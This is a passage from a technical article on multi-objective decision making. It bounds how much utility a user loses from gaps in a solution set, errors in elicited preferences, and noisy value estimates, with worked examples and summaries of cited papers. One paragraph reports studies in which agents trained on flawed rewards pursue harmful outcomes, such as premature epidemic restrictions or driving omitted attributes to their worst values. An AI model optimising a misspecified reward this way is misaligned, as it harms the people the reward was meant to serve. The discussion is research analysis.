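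By the definition of the multiplicative ε, some v′ in S satisfies (1 + ε)v′ᵢ ≥ v*ᵢ on every objective. For an increasing and positively homogeneous u,

u(v*) ≤ u((1 + ε)v′) = (1 + ε)u(v′),

so the best member of S keeps at least a share 1/(1 + ε) of the best achievable utility. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) states its guarantee with a single factor γ, which corresponds to 1 + ε here, so the share is 1/γ. If u multiplies by c² instead of c, as the plain product v₁v₂ does, the share is 1/(1 + ε)².

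The set {B, C} has a multiplicative ε of 2, which guarantees a third of the best utility, or a ninth for the product. The table compares both guarantees with what each user actually loses. The values of L for the geometric mean and the product hold only when both objectives are between 2 and 9, as they are for A, B and C.

| Utility | L | Bound Lε | Actual loss | Guaranteed share | Actual share |
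|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, w = 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 33% | 92% |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 4 | 33% | 33% |
| Maximum | 1 | 4 | 0 | 33% | 100% |
| Geometric mean | 1.3 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 33% | 71% |
| Product | 18 | 72 | 18 | 11% | 50% |

A share of utility is meaningful only if zero utility is a meaningful reference point. Adding 10 to the minimum doesn't change the user's choices or the losses, but it raises the share that {B, C} keeps from 33% to 75%. The proof then no longer applies, because the function is no longer homogeneous. The additive bound doesn't have this problem, because a constant cancels out of every difference.

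### Utilities with no Lipschitz constant

The inequality u(v′) ≥ u(m) from the additive proof holds for every increasing utility, with or without a Lipschitz constant. Since m is at most ε below v* on each objective, the best member of S is always at least as good as the user's favourite policy would be after losing ε on every objective. The proof uses the constant L only to convert that loss of ε into a loss of utility. Without L, the utility at the lowered vector may be far below the utility at v*. Peng and colleagues, who work with the utility of single runs, assume a smooth utility for this reason and remark that worst-case guarantees seem to need smoothness.

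Thresholds are the clearest example. Suppose a user gets a utility of 1 if both objectives reach 6, and 0 otherwise. A = (6, 6) gives this user a utility of 1. If S contains (5.99, 6) instead of A, along with B and C, then ε is only 0.01, but the user's utility falls from 1 to 0. The loss stays the same for any smaller ε above zero.

S still provides a guarantee, with a safety margin. If some policy reaches 6 + ε on both objectives, then S contains a policy that reaches 6 on both. A developer who knows that ε is at most 0.01 can promise to meet a threshold of 6 whenever 6.01 is achievable on both objectives. If some policy reaches 6 on both but none reaches 6.01, S is only guaranteed to contain a policy that reaches 5.99 on both, and the user can decide whether that is acceptable.

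Few real requirements are that sharp, so a finite L will often exist. If the user's utility instead rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the lower of the two objectives goes from 5.9 to 6, then L is 10 and the loss from (5.99, 6) is 0.1. L grows as the rise gets steeper, and in the limit of a true threshold no finite L is enough.

Rounding produces many small jumps instead of one large one. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, by Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, gives the example of someone gathering fish and wood for a feast, where grilling one fish takes two units of wood. The utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the wood, rounded down. The paper applies this utility to the outcome of a single evening, but u here applies to averages. An average of 3 fish and 6 units of wood would then give a utility of 3, while an average of 3 fish and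 5.99 units would give 2.

An ε of up to 1 lowers the fish by at most 1 and the rounded half of the wood by at most 1, so the user loses at most one grilled fish. Losing one hardly matters if the user could have had 300, but it leaves nothing if the user could have had only one.

A jump in the utility also does little harm if S contains a good policy on the side with higher utility. Rodriguez-Soto's example of a utility with no best policy has two actions, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). The utility is half the first objective plus the second, with a bonus of 1 if the first is above zero. A policy that takes the first action with probability p gets 2 − p/2 when p is positive, but only 1 when p is zero. Suppose S contains the policies with p = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, so its ε is 0.05. The best of them, at p = 0.1, gets 1.95, which is 0.05 below the least upper bound of 2.

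Under a lexicographic order, we can't measure a loss in utility, but we can still measure it in each objective. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé mention a company that cares about its environmental impact only as long as this doesn't reduce its profit by even one cent, and set such preferences aside as an edge case. Suppose profit comes first and the best achievable vector is (9, 8). If S contains (8.99, 7.99) and (8.995, 1), it has an ε of 0.01. The company picks (8.995, 1) because its profit is 0.005 higher, and loses 7 on the environment relative to (9, 8).

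The chosen policy is guaranteed only to be within ε of the best achievable profit, the company's top priority. The company can also guarantee an environmental value of at least 8 − ε if it treats small differences in profit as ties. To do this, it considers every policy in S whose profit is within ε of the highest in S, and chooses the one with the best environmental value. The close substitute for (9, 8) is always among these policies, since its profit is at least 9 − ε and no policy in S has a profit above 9. With three objectives this method can fail, because a policy that does much better on the second objective may exclude the substitute before the third objective is considered.

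Root functions are continuous, but their slope grows without limit near zero. Under the geometric mean, a policy worth (0.01, 100) has a utility of 1 and a policy worth (0, 100) has a utility of 0, so an error of 0.01 on one objective removes all the utility. The slope of the plain product, by contrast, is large only where the values are large, and its Lipschitz constant is 2M when both objectives lie between 0 and M.

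For the geometric mean of two objectives between 0 and M, the coverage loss is at most √(Mε). This bound shrinks to zero with ε, but slowly. With M = 100, the bound is 1 when ε is 0.01, and reducing it to 0.1 requires an ε of 0.0001. Peng and colleagues assume only uniform continuity, which is weaker than Lipschitz continuity, meaning that for any tolerated change in utility there is some distance within which the change stays below it. If every policy is known to keep both objectives above a positive floor, the geometric mean has a Lipschitz constant again, as in the table.

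The ratio guarantee works better for utilities that involve roots, such as the geometric mean, because the geometric mean is homogeneous and the proof doesn't use its slope. A set with a multiplicative ε of 0.1 keeps at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the best achievable geometric mean, even when values are close to zero. In such a set, (0, 100) can't substitute for (0.01, 100), because multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0.

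In an example from Peng and colleagues, a taxi robot with a short shift can serve three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each, worth (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). No linear utility makes (1, 1) the best choice, so a set built for linear users can leave it out. That set has an additive ε of only 1 ride, but no finite multiplicative ε. A user who values balance, with the geometric mean as their utility, gets 1 from the missing policy and 0 from either of the others.

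## How wrong the elicited utility is, and what that costs

If S is fixed and its recorded values are exact, then η is zero and the selection loss depends only on how û differs from u over the members of S.

### The 2δ bound

Let s* be the member of S with the highest true utility and ŝ the member that û selects. At each of them u and û differ by at most δ, so

u(s*) − u(ŝ) ≤ [û(s*) + δ] − [û(ŝ) − δ]
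= û(s*) − û(ŝ) + 2δ
≤ 2δ.

The last step holds because ŝ maximizes û, so û(s*) can't be higher than û(ŝ). The factor of 2 is needed because û can undervalue the best policy and overvalue another one at the same time.

The proof needs no Lipschitz constant and doesn't require u to be increasing. It uses û only at the finitely many points in S. If û has a threshold at 5.9 when the user's real threshold is 6, the error causes no loss unless some member of S falls between the two. If one does, the user can lose all the utility that depends on meeting the threshold.

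No smaller multiple of δ would work. Take S = {B, C}, a true user weight of 0.54 on the first objective, and an elicited weight of 0.50.

| | B = (9, 2) | C = (2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility u (w = 0.54) | 5.78 | 5.22 |
| Elicited utility û (w = 0.50) | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Error u − û | 0.28 | −0.28 |

Here δ is 0.28. The elicited utility is the same for both policies, and if the tie is broken in favor of C, the user loses 0.56, exactly 2δ. The same loss can occur without a tie. With an elicited weight of 0.499, û is strictly higher for C, and the loss of 0.56 is just below the bound of 0.574.

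### Scale, constants and differences

Rescaling û or adding a constant to it changes no choice. If û is twice u, it always selects the right policy, yet the gap between û and u at A is 6. The proof works for every rescaled and shifted version of û, so δ should be measured with the multiplier and constant that minimize the largest gap. Shrinking û almost to a constant halfway between the highest and lowest true utilities in S brings the largest gap down to half the range of u. So 2δ, measured this way, never exceeds the difference in true utility between the best and worst members of S.

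The opposite mistake is to trust a small gap without checking the scale of u. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a tiny multiple of a reward function and its negative are very close together, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. The 2δ bound still holds, because every loss is also tiny on that scale, but δ is informative only when compared with the range of u over S. In the table, a loss of 0.56 is the entire difference in u between B and C.

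Constants drop out because a choice depends only on differences. Write e(s) for the error u(s) − û(s). Since û(s*) − û(ŝ) is at most zero,

u(s*) − u(ŝ) ≤ e(s*) − e(ŝ) ≤ (largest e in S) − (smallest e in S).

If û overvalues every policy by 5, this spread is zero, and so is the loss. With the best constant, the spread equals 2δ. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* likewise bounds the error in the difference between any two policies, so the loss of the selected policy is at most that bound, with no factor of 2.

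Skalse and colleagues use these facts to define a distance between reward functions. They remove the parts of each reward that affect no comparison between policies, divide what remains by its size, and then measure how far apart the two results are. They prove that this distance bounds the worst-case loss, as a share of the range of true utility, from above and below up to constant factors. The upper bound also holds for any S made of policies from the same problem, but the lower bound doesn't, because the two policies on which the rewards disagree most may not be in S.

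### Errors in the weights

For linear utilities, the error at s is (w − ŵ)·s, and the bound becomes

selection loss ≤ largest value of (w − ŵ)·(s − s′) over all s and s′ in S.

In the table, w − ŵ is (0.04, −0.04) and B − C is (7, −7), which gives 0.56 again. If A is also in S, the bound stays at 0.56, but w and ŵ both select A, so the user loses nothing.

A developer can't evaluate this formula directly because w is unknown, but the user's answers narrow it down. If the user prefers (6, 6) to both B and C, and the answers are right, then w lies between 3/7 and 4/7. An elicited weight of 0.5 is then off by at most 1/14, and the loss from choosing between B and C is at most 1. With more objectives, a developer can solve a linear program for each pair of policies to find the largest loss over all the weights that fit the answers.

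A cruder bound uses only the size of the weight error. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who judge an automated decision rule, such as one for allocating kidneys, by several priorities. Each priority's utility varies by at most 1 between rules. They prove that if the absolute errors in the weights sum to 0.1, the selected rule is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. Applying that limit of 1 directly to the difference between the selected rule and the best one halves the bound to 0.1.

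Weight error is a poor guide to the actual loss, however. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give the example of a robot vehicle that trades path length against jerky motion. The user weights the two equally, and two estimates of these weights are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both estimates make the same angle with the true weights and have the same squared error, but the first leads to a loss of 0.08 and the second to a loss of 0.52. When the vehicle has to reach a different goal, the weights stay the same but the available paths change, and the first estimate now leads to a loss of 0.17 and the second to none.

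They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large even when the estimated weights point in almost exactly the right direction. This is consistent with the bound above because their worst case lets the differences between trajectories grow without limit, whereas the largest difference in a fixed S is a known number.

In three robot tasks, researchers compared the alignment between estimated and true weights with the share of achievable reward the robot collected. The correlation between the two averaged between 0.41 and 0.45, and ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 for single combinations of user and task. The researchers drew the estimates at random instead of learning them, so many were further from the true weights than a reasonable elicitation would leave them. This makes the results weaker evidence about small errors.

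### Weights that no comparison can reveal

A weight can be badly wrong at no cost if the policies barely differ on that objective. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, illustrate this with three policies worth

(1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η),

where η here is just a small positive number. Suppose it is 0.001. A user with true weights (1, 1, 1) gets utilities of 1, 2 and 1.001. If the estimate is (1, 1, 50), the third weight is off by 49, but the estimated utilities are 1, 2 and 1.05. The largest error is 0.049, and û still selects the second policy.

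We should expect errors like this, because a user who can't perceive a difference of 0.001 can't reveal the third weight by comparing these policies. Shao and colleagues bound the error in the utility of each achievable policy. Bounding the weight error and multiplying that bound by the size of the value vectors would give a useless result here.

Their user has an unknown non-negative weight for each of k objectives and compares pairs of policies. The user names the better policy if their utilities differ by more than a precision τ (ε in the paper), and otherwise calls them indistinguishable. Nobody can judge a policy from a table of states and actions, so the user can instead see at most k + 1 example runs of each policy, with probabilities chosen so that the weighted average of the runs equals the policy's value vector.

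The algorithm knows the decision problem and proceeds in three steps:

1. It computes the best policy for each single objective and asks the user to compare them. The winner becomes the benchmark. It then adds further policies one at a time, each chosen to have a large component in a direction that the earlier ones don't cover.
2. It estimates how much each added policy is worth relative to the benchmark. To do so, it mixes the better of the two with a "do nothing" policy, which is worth zero on every objective, and adjusts the mixture until the user can't tell it from the other. If a 60% chance of the benchmark seems as good as some policy, that policy is worth about 60% of the benchmark.
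3. It solves the resulting linear equations for ŵ and computes the best policy for those weights.

This takes on the order of k log(k/τ) comparisons. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the loss by

O((√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) · τ^(1/3)),

where d, which is at most k, is the number of independent directions in which the value vectors vary. Theorem 2 improves this to

O(k^(13/6) · τ^(1/3))

by ignoring directions in which no policy has a component above a cutoff. Setting the cutoff requires an estimate of τ, which the algorithm can get by asking the user to compare the benchmark with slightly diluted versions of itself.

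The cube root comes from choosing this cutoff to balance two errors. Solving for a weight along a direction in which the policies barely differ magnifies the imprecision of the answers, which produces an error proportional to τ/c² when the cutoff is c. Ignoring directions below the cutoff adds an error proportional to c. The two errors balance when c is proportional to the cube root of τ, so the total error is also proportional to the cube root of τ.

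To cut the bound on the loss by a factor of 10, the user would have to make comparisons 1,000 times as precise. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better dependence on τ is possible. The bounds also grow with the number of objectives, k. With the 17 attributes of the Los Angeles housing study, k^(13/6) is about 460, and if the policies vary in all 17 directions, the corresponding factor in Theorem 1 exceeds 10¹⁵. Both theorems also assume that the user never errs when the difference is larger than τ, but real people do make such errors.

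The theorems concern a policy optimised for ŵ after elicitation, not one chosen from a ready-made set. But the proofs bound the utility error for every policy in the problem, so δ is of the same order for any S.

### Wrong form and missing objectives

More comparisons can correct the estimated utility if only its weights are wrong, but if its functional form is wrong, δ can't fall below some minimum however much data is collected. Suppose the user's true utility is the minimum of the two objectives and S contains B, C and (5, 5). As noted earlier, no linear utility selects (5, 5), so the user always loses 3. Since the loss is at most 2δ, δ is at least 1.5 whatever the weights.

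The same wrong form can be harmless on another set. If S is {A, B, C}, multiplying the equal-weight utility by 8 and subtracting 42 gives 6, 2 and 2, the minimums of the three vectors. So δ is zero, even though the two functions differ almost everywhere else.

A developer can notice that û has the wrong form by checking how well it fits the user's answers. For example, no choice of weights fits a user who prefers (5, 5) to both B and C. A missing objective may not be detectable from the answers. If u puts a weight of 0.25 on a third objective that û omits, the omission can cause a loss of up to 0.25 times the range of that objective over S. The developer can't compute that range because nobody recorded the objective's values. The planner also wasn't set up to search for policies that do well on that objective, which can add to the coverage loss.

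The format of the questions can also hide an objective. Someone may want a rule not to harm one group disproportionately, which depends on what the rule does across all cases. Flanigan and Si prove that questions about single cases can't reveal whether a person has certain priorities of this kind. Asking people to compare whole policies avoids the problem, as long as each policy's description includes its effect on the groups.

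*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) offers some evidence on which errors do most harm. The researchers trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and a video game. Four of the rewards had wrong weights, and only one of those reduced the true reward. The other five replaced or omitted a measure, or applied it to only part of the domain, and four of those reduced the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, a reward that ignored political cost led larger models to impose restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. Nine cases are few, and the results depend on how severe the researchers made each flaw.

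These agents also trained against the flawed reward, which lets an error cause more loss than it could if the reward were only used to choose from a finished set. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if such optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which optimising a utility can be catastrophic even when it depends on every attribute. When û is only used to choose from S, the selection loss can't exceed the range of u over S.

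### Average accuracy and worst-case loss

With real users, developers can't compare û with u. Instead, they often report how many of the user's comparisons û predicts correctly, but a high score doesn't bound δ.

One reason is that the comparisons may not test the difference that decides the final choice. Suppose a user with a true weight of 0.54 compares (6, 6) with B and with C, and prefers (6, 6) both times. An elicited weight of 0.46 predicts both answers, so its accuracy is 100%. But if the choice is then between B and C, it selects C and the user loses 0.56. Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to test sets in general. A test set can only show that a learned reward is accurate on the kind of data it contains, and optimising the reward moves the policy away from that data.

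Even a test that covers all of S can miss the problem, because a single policy that û badly overvalues will be selected. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction whose two switches give four possible settings. Humans value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. If a learned utility matches the first three values but gives the collision a value of 1, maximizing it selects the collision. Cross and colleagues also prove that an error on a single outcome is always enough to allow this, unless people already give some outcome the highest possible score. With 25 candidate policies, as in the housing study, û can be right about 24 of them and the worst can still be selected.

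Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the largest loss that a reported score allows. If û orders a share A of all pairs of K policies correctly, and true utilities lie between 0 and 1, the loss can be as high as

(1 − A) · K(K − 1)/2,

up to a maximum of 1. With 25 policies there are 300 pairs, so getting 299 of them right still allows a loss of almost 1. This happens when one policy is far better than all the others and û swaps it with the runner-up.

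Correlations give little more protection. Suppose 12 of the 25 policies have a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and û is correct except that it gives one bad policy a 1. The correlation between û and u is 0.92, but if the bad policy is selected from the tie, the user gets a utility of 0 instead of 1. Viola examined 51 correlations printed in eleven papers that test robot policies in simulators or similar stand-ins. None was high enough to guarantee that picking a policy for each task by its score would lose at most five percentage points of success. Viola recommends a statistic that measures how much true performance differs between policies the evaluator ranks in the wrong order, because the largest loss possible at a given value of the statistic is proportional to that value.

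Conversely, low accuracy can be harmless. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies language models that generate several responses and return the one a reward model scores highest, which is also a choice from a finite set. In one of its constructions, most responses have nearly the same true reward, and the reward model scores each of them too high or too low at random, by slightly more than their true rewards differ. It misorders about a quarter of the pairs among those responses, but choosing the worse response in such a pair loses very little true reward.

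All these guarantees describe the worst case, and the average loss is often far smaller. Suppose again that S = {B, C}, and that every user's elicited weight is 0.04 too low. Only users whose true weight is between 0.50 and 0.54 get the wrong policy, and most of them lose less than 0.56. If true weights are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average loss across all users is about 0.011. Halving the weight error halves both the share of users who get the wrong policy and the average amount they lose, so it cuts the overall average loss to a quarter. Viola proves a similar result for evaluators with independent random errors. When true outcomes are spread smoothly, the expected loss shrinks at least as fast as the square of the error.

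Flanigan and Si measured the same contrast in simulations with five features. Their simulated people had to answer even when they couldn't decide between two options, and the learning algorithm didn't account for this. When undecided, some flipped a coin, some went by their most important feature, and others favoured the option most like themselves. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the utility at stake. The averages cover random choices among five options, and the worst case covers any options the features allow.

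| How the person answered when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured the option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Coin flips produced the lowest average loss but not the lowest worst-case loss. People who went by their most important feature led the algorithm to overweight that feature. Its mistakes then usually favoured something they cared about, which limited the worst-case loss.

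## The joint bound, and when the two errors amplify or mask each other

In practice, S has gaps, û is somewhat wrong, and the recorded value vectors are estimates, all at once. The bound Lε on the coverage loss holds regardless of the other errors. But the bound 2δ on the selection loss was derived for exact recorded values, so it needs an extra term before the two bounds can be added.

### The additive bound

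Write v(s) for the true value vector of a policy s and r(s) for its recorded vector. The two differ by at most η on each objective. The selection step takes the policy ŝ with the highest û(r(s)). If s* is the member of S with the highest true utility, then

u(v(s*)) ≤ û(v(s*)) + δ
≤ û(r(s*)) + δ + L̂η
≤ û(r(ŝ)) + δ + L̂η
≤ û(v(ŝ)) + δ + 2L̂η
≤ u(v(ŝ)) + 2δ + 2L̂η.

The first and last lines exchange u for û and back again, at a cost of δ each time. The second and fourth lines move between true and recorded vectors. Each of these moves costs at most L̂η, where L̂ is the Lipschitz constant of û in the maximum norm. The third line costs nothing, because ŝ has the highest û of all the recorded vectors. The selection loss is therefore at most 2δ + 2L̂η, and adding the coverage bound gives

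total loss ≤ Lε + 2δ + 2L̂η.

Each quantity refers to a different set of vectors, and mixing them up can invalidate the bound.

| Quantity | What it compares | Where it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Front vectors with the true vectors of S | Every vector on the front |
| L | u at two vectors | The front, S and the lowered vectors m used in the coverage proof |
| δ | u with û | The true vectors of S |
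| η | Recorded with true vectors | Every member of S |
| L̂ | û at two vectors | Each true vector of S and its recorded version |

For linear users, an ε certified from recorded values must first increase by 2η, as explained earlier. If both Lipschitz constants equal 1, the joint bound then becomes ε + 2δ + 4η.

A developer may find it easier to measure δ on the recorded vectors, since users see those when comparing policies. The proof then moves from true to recorded vectors under u instead of û, and the last term becomes 2Lη. This version also holds when û has jumps, provided that u has none.

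No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the user's utility is the minimum of the two objectives, and S contains D = (5, 8) and E = (8, 3) but is missing A = (6, 6). D is 1 worse than A on the first objective, so ε is 1. Let the elicited utility û be the minimum of v₁ − 0.5 and v₂ + 0.5, which is 0.5 too low at D and 0.5 too high at E. Suppose the records also understate D's first value and overstate E's second value by 0.5 each. The recorded vectors are then (4.5, 8) for D and (8, 3.5) for E, and û is 4 for both. If the tie is broken by selecting E, the user gets a utility of 3, whereas A would have given 6. The loss of 3 equals the bound, and each of the bound's three terms contributes 1.

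The same example shows why δ and L̂ must refer to the same scaling of û. Doubling û and subtracting 4 makes it agree with u at both D and E, so δ falls to zero. But doubling also raises L̂ from 1 to 2, and the bound is still 3. When the recorded values are inexact, the best multiplier for û is the one that minimises δ + L̂η, which may not be the one that minimises δ.

### The winner's curse in the recorded values

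The term 2L̂η describes a case where the records overstate the chosen policy and understate the best one. We should expect the overstatement, because an overestimated policy is more likely to be chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the chosen option's value is on average below its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

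More options make this worse. With 25 equally good policies, the number in the Los Angeles housing study, the highest estimate would average 1.97 standard deviations above the truth, and with 100 policies it would average 2.51. Adding policies to S can therefore lower ε while raising η.

Disappointment can occur without loss, though, as when all three options are worth zero and every choice is equally good. The table gives results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. A wrong choice results in a loss of at least the gap between adjacent values, which gives the minimum loss in the last column.

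| Spacing of true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best | Average loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.06 |

As the options move apart, disappointment falls steadily, but the loss rises and then falls, because mistakes do little harm when the options are nearly equal and are rare when they are far apart. The disappointment figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a spacing of 1.

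The distinction also limits what a correction can do. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull estimates towards what was plausible beforehand. If all the estimates are equally noisy and move towards the same mean by the same factor, their order doesn't change. The developer then has a less biased forecast but makes the same choice, with the same loss. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) objects that recent corrections fix only the evaluation of a policy and can't help find a more effective one.

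*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) applies this to a whole solution set. Branke simulates users who each choose the policy that looks best to them based on noisy values, then scores each choice by its true value. Both objectives are costs, so lower scores are better, and the noise on each is uniform between −η and η.

| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.2 |
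|---|---|---|
| Linear users: apparent average cost | 12.75 | 7.06 |
| Linear users: true average cost | 12.96 | 13.41 |
| Chebyshev users: apparent average cost | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| Chebyshev users: true average cost | 1.11 | 1.33 |

More noise makes the set look much better but leaves its users worse off. The true cost rises by about 4% for linear users but by 20% for Chebyshev users. Branke notes that many papers avoid the inflated scores by using the true values throughout. This method also hides the problem, because it assumes that users choose from the true values too, and so does not reward an algorithm for estimating them accurately.

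As with errors in û, only differences between policies matter. The gap between the largest and smallest values of û(r(s)) − û(v(s)) over S can therefore replace 2L̂η. This gap is zero if û is linear and the records overstate every policy's values by the same vector.

This cancellation fails for non-linear utilities. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates this with a simulated submarine that trades treasure against time. The experiment adds an error to the values of the ten Pareto-optimal policies and lets 1,000 randomly drawn users of each type choose among them. When the error was the same for all policies, linear users never chose wrongly. Users with a time threshold made a substantial number of wrong choices even when the error was tiny, and almost all their choices were wrong when it was large. In one case, the threshold was −13 and a policy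 had true values of 18.5 for treasure and −14 for time. Adding 2.5 to every value raised this policy's time value above the threshold and moved the policy from eighth place to first. A threshold utility has no finite L̂, so the joint bound does not limit the loss here.

When the error differed between policies, linear users also made mistakes, though fewer than threshold users and with smaller losses. Chebyshev users chose wrongly more often than linear users, but at larger errors they lost slightly less as a share of the worst possible loss.

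Average accuracy doesn't guarantee a small η either, since η depends on the model's worst error in S. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a problem of choosing a treatment level between 0 and 1. The fitted model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from random treatment assignment, and the evaluation uses data that were not used for fitting. Even so, the chosen treatment has a true outcome of zero, so its entire predicted benefit is error. Optimisation has moved the choice to a region with few data, where the model is much less accurate.

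### Preferences stated after seeing the results

In a-posteriori selection, a user may look at the available trade-offs before choosing a preference. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability for each preference separately is then too weak. The 5% of datasets on which it fails can differ between preferences, so the user may choose a preference for which the guarantee fails on the dataset at hand.

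Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, proves a guarantee for all linear preferences at once. The learner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 on each objective, but not the transition probabilities. It samples every combination of state and action equally often from a simulator. Afterwards it can return a policy for any weights without further sampling, and with high probability all these policies are within ε of optimal. Apart from some logarithmic factors, the number of samples this requires is proportional to

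n · a · H³/ε² · min{n, 1 + ln m},

where n is the number of states, a the number of actions, m the number of objectives and H = 1/(1 − γ). Wang also proves that no method can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Going from 2 objectives to 17 raises the last factor only from 1.7 to 3.8 if there are at least four states, but halving ε takes four times as many samples.

This guarantee combines with elicitation error in a slightly different way. If v* is the value vector of the best policy for the true weights w, and v̂ is that of the policy returned for ŵ, then

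w·v* − w·v̂ ≤ ε + (w − ŵ)·(v* − v̂).

The bound has no separate term for η because ε already includes the effect of estimating the transitions. The proof applies the guarantee at the elicited weights, which the learner uses to choose a policy. The weight error must therefore be measured at v* as well as at the chosen policy, even though v* may be a policy nobody has computed.

### The ratio form

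Botros and colleagues prove a bound on relative cost that covers an imperfect solver and a finite sample of weights. Suppose that, at any weights, the solver returns a plan costing at most α times the optimum. After sampling, the algorithm has a regret bound for each neighbourhood, the region between a group of solved weights. Divide this bound by the lowest cost discovered at the neighbourhood's corners, and let β be the largest result over all neighbourhoods. Theorem 3 of Botros and colleagues states that for every weight vector, some stored plan costs at most

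α(β + 1)

times the optimum.

The proof starts from the flat surface through the discovered costs at the corners of a neighbourhood. Each of these costs is at most α times the optimal cost at that corner, so the surface is at most α times as high as the flat surface through the optimal costs. By concavity, that second surface lies on or below the true optimal cost. At any weights in the neighbourhood, some stored plan costs no more than the first surface plus the regret bound, and so no more than the regret bound plus α times the optimum. The regret bound is at most αβ times the optimum, because the optimal cost inside the neighbourhood can't be lower than the lowest optimal cost at a corner, which is at least 1/α times the lowest discovered cost. Adding α and αβ gives the factor in the theorem.

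The theorem assumes that the user's weights are known when choosing a plan. Now suppose that each elicited weight is within a factor 1 + ρ of the true one, in either direction. With non-negative costs, replacing w by ŵ changes the weighted cost of any plan by at most this factor. Write c(s, w) for the cost of plan s at weights w, ŝ for the stored plan that is cheapest at ŵ, and s° for the plan that is truly best for the user. Then

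c(ŝ, w) ≤ (1 + ρ) · c(ŝ, ŵ)
≤ (1 + ρ) · α(β + 1) · c(s°, ŵ)
≤ (1 + ρ)² · α(β + 1) · c(s°, w).

The second line uses Theorem 3 at the elicited weights and the fact that s° can't have a lower cost at ŵ than the optimum there. With α = 1.1, β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the user's cost is at most 1.40 times the lowest possible. The solver and the sampled weights contribute a factor of 1.155, and the elicited weights contribute another factor of 1.21.

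Multiplying all the elicited weights by the same number doesn't change which policy is selected, so the largest ratio ŵᵢ/wᵢ divided by the smallest can replace (1 + ρ)². If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the elicited weights are (0.6, 0.4), the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which gives a factor of 1.5. If û leaves out an objective that the user cares about even slightly, the smallest ratio is zero and there is no finite bound.

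For positive values that the user wants to maximise, the same argument gives a guaranteed share. If S has a multiplicative coverage error of ε, the user keeps at least

1 / [(1 + ε)(1 + ρ)²]

of the best achievable utility.

### When one error makes the other worse

The losses themselves don't necessarily add up, even though the bound sums its terms. In the running example, A = (6, 6), B = (9, 2) and C = (2, 9). Suppose the true weight on the first objective is 0.52 and the elicited weight is 0.48. The user's true utilities are then 6 for A, 5.64 for B and 5.36 for C.

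| Solution set S | Weight used | Chosen policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 0.52 | A | 0 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.48 | A | 0 |
| {B, C} | 0.52 | B | 0.36 |
| {B, C} | 0.48 | C | 0.64 |

The elicitation error alone causes no loss, because A is the best choice at both the true and estimated weights. The absence of A alone causes a loss of 0.36, but both errors together cause a loss of 0.64. Without A, the choice is between B and C, which tie at a weight of 0.5. The true and estimated weights fall on opposite sides of that tie, so the estimated weight leads to the worse of the two.

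On û's original scale, δ is 0.28 whether or not A is in S, so the selection bound is 0.56 in both cases. The actual selection loss is 0 with A and 0.28 without it. The ratio form is also loose. When A is missing, using the coverage ratio for linear users, it guarantees 78% of the best utility, while the user actually keeps 89%.

This makes it hard to say how much of a loss each error caused. If the set is complete and the weights are correct, removing A raises the loss by 0.36, and then making the weights wrong adds another 0.28. In the opposite order, the wrong weights add nothing and removing A adds 0.64. The split into coverage loss and selection loss always assumes that the set changes before the weights. The split is exact, but fixing the set can remove more than the coverage loss. In this example, adding A back eliminates the entire 0.64.

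### When one error hides the other

Now suppose the true weight is 0.5, the elicited weight is 0.6 and S is {A, C}. The elicited utilities are 6 for A and 4.8 for C, so the user gets A. A is also the best policy at the true weight, so the loss is zero. Adding B to S reduces ε from 3 to 0. But B has an elicited utility of 6.2, so the selection step picks B. Its true utility is 5.5, and the user loses 0.5.

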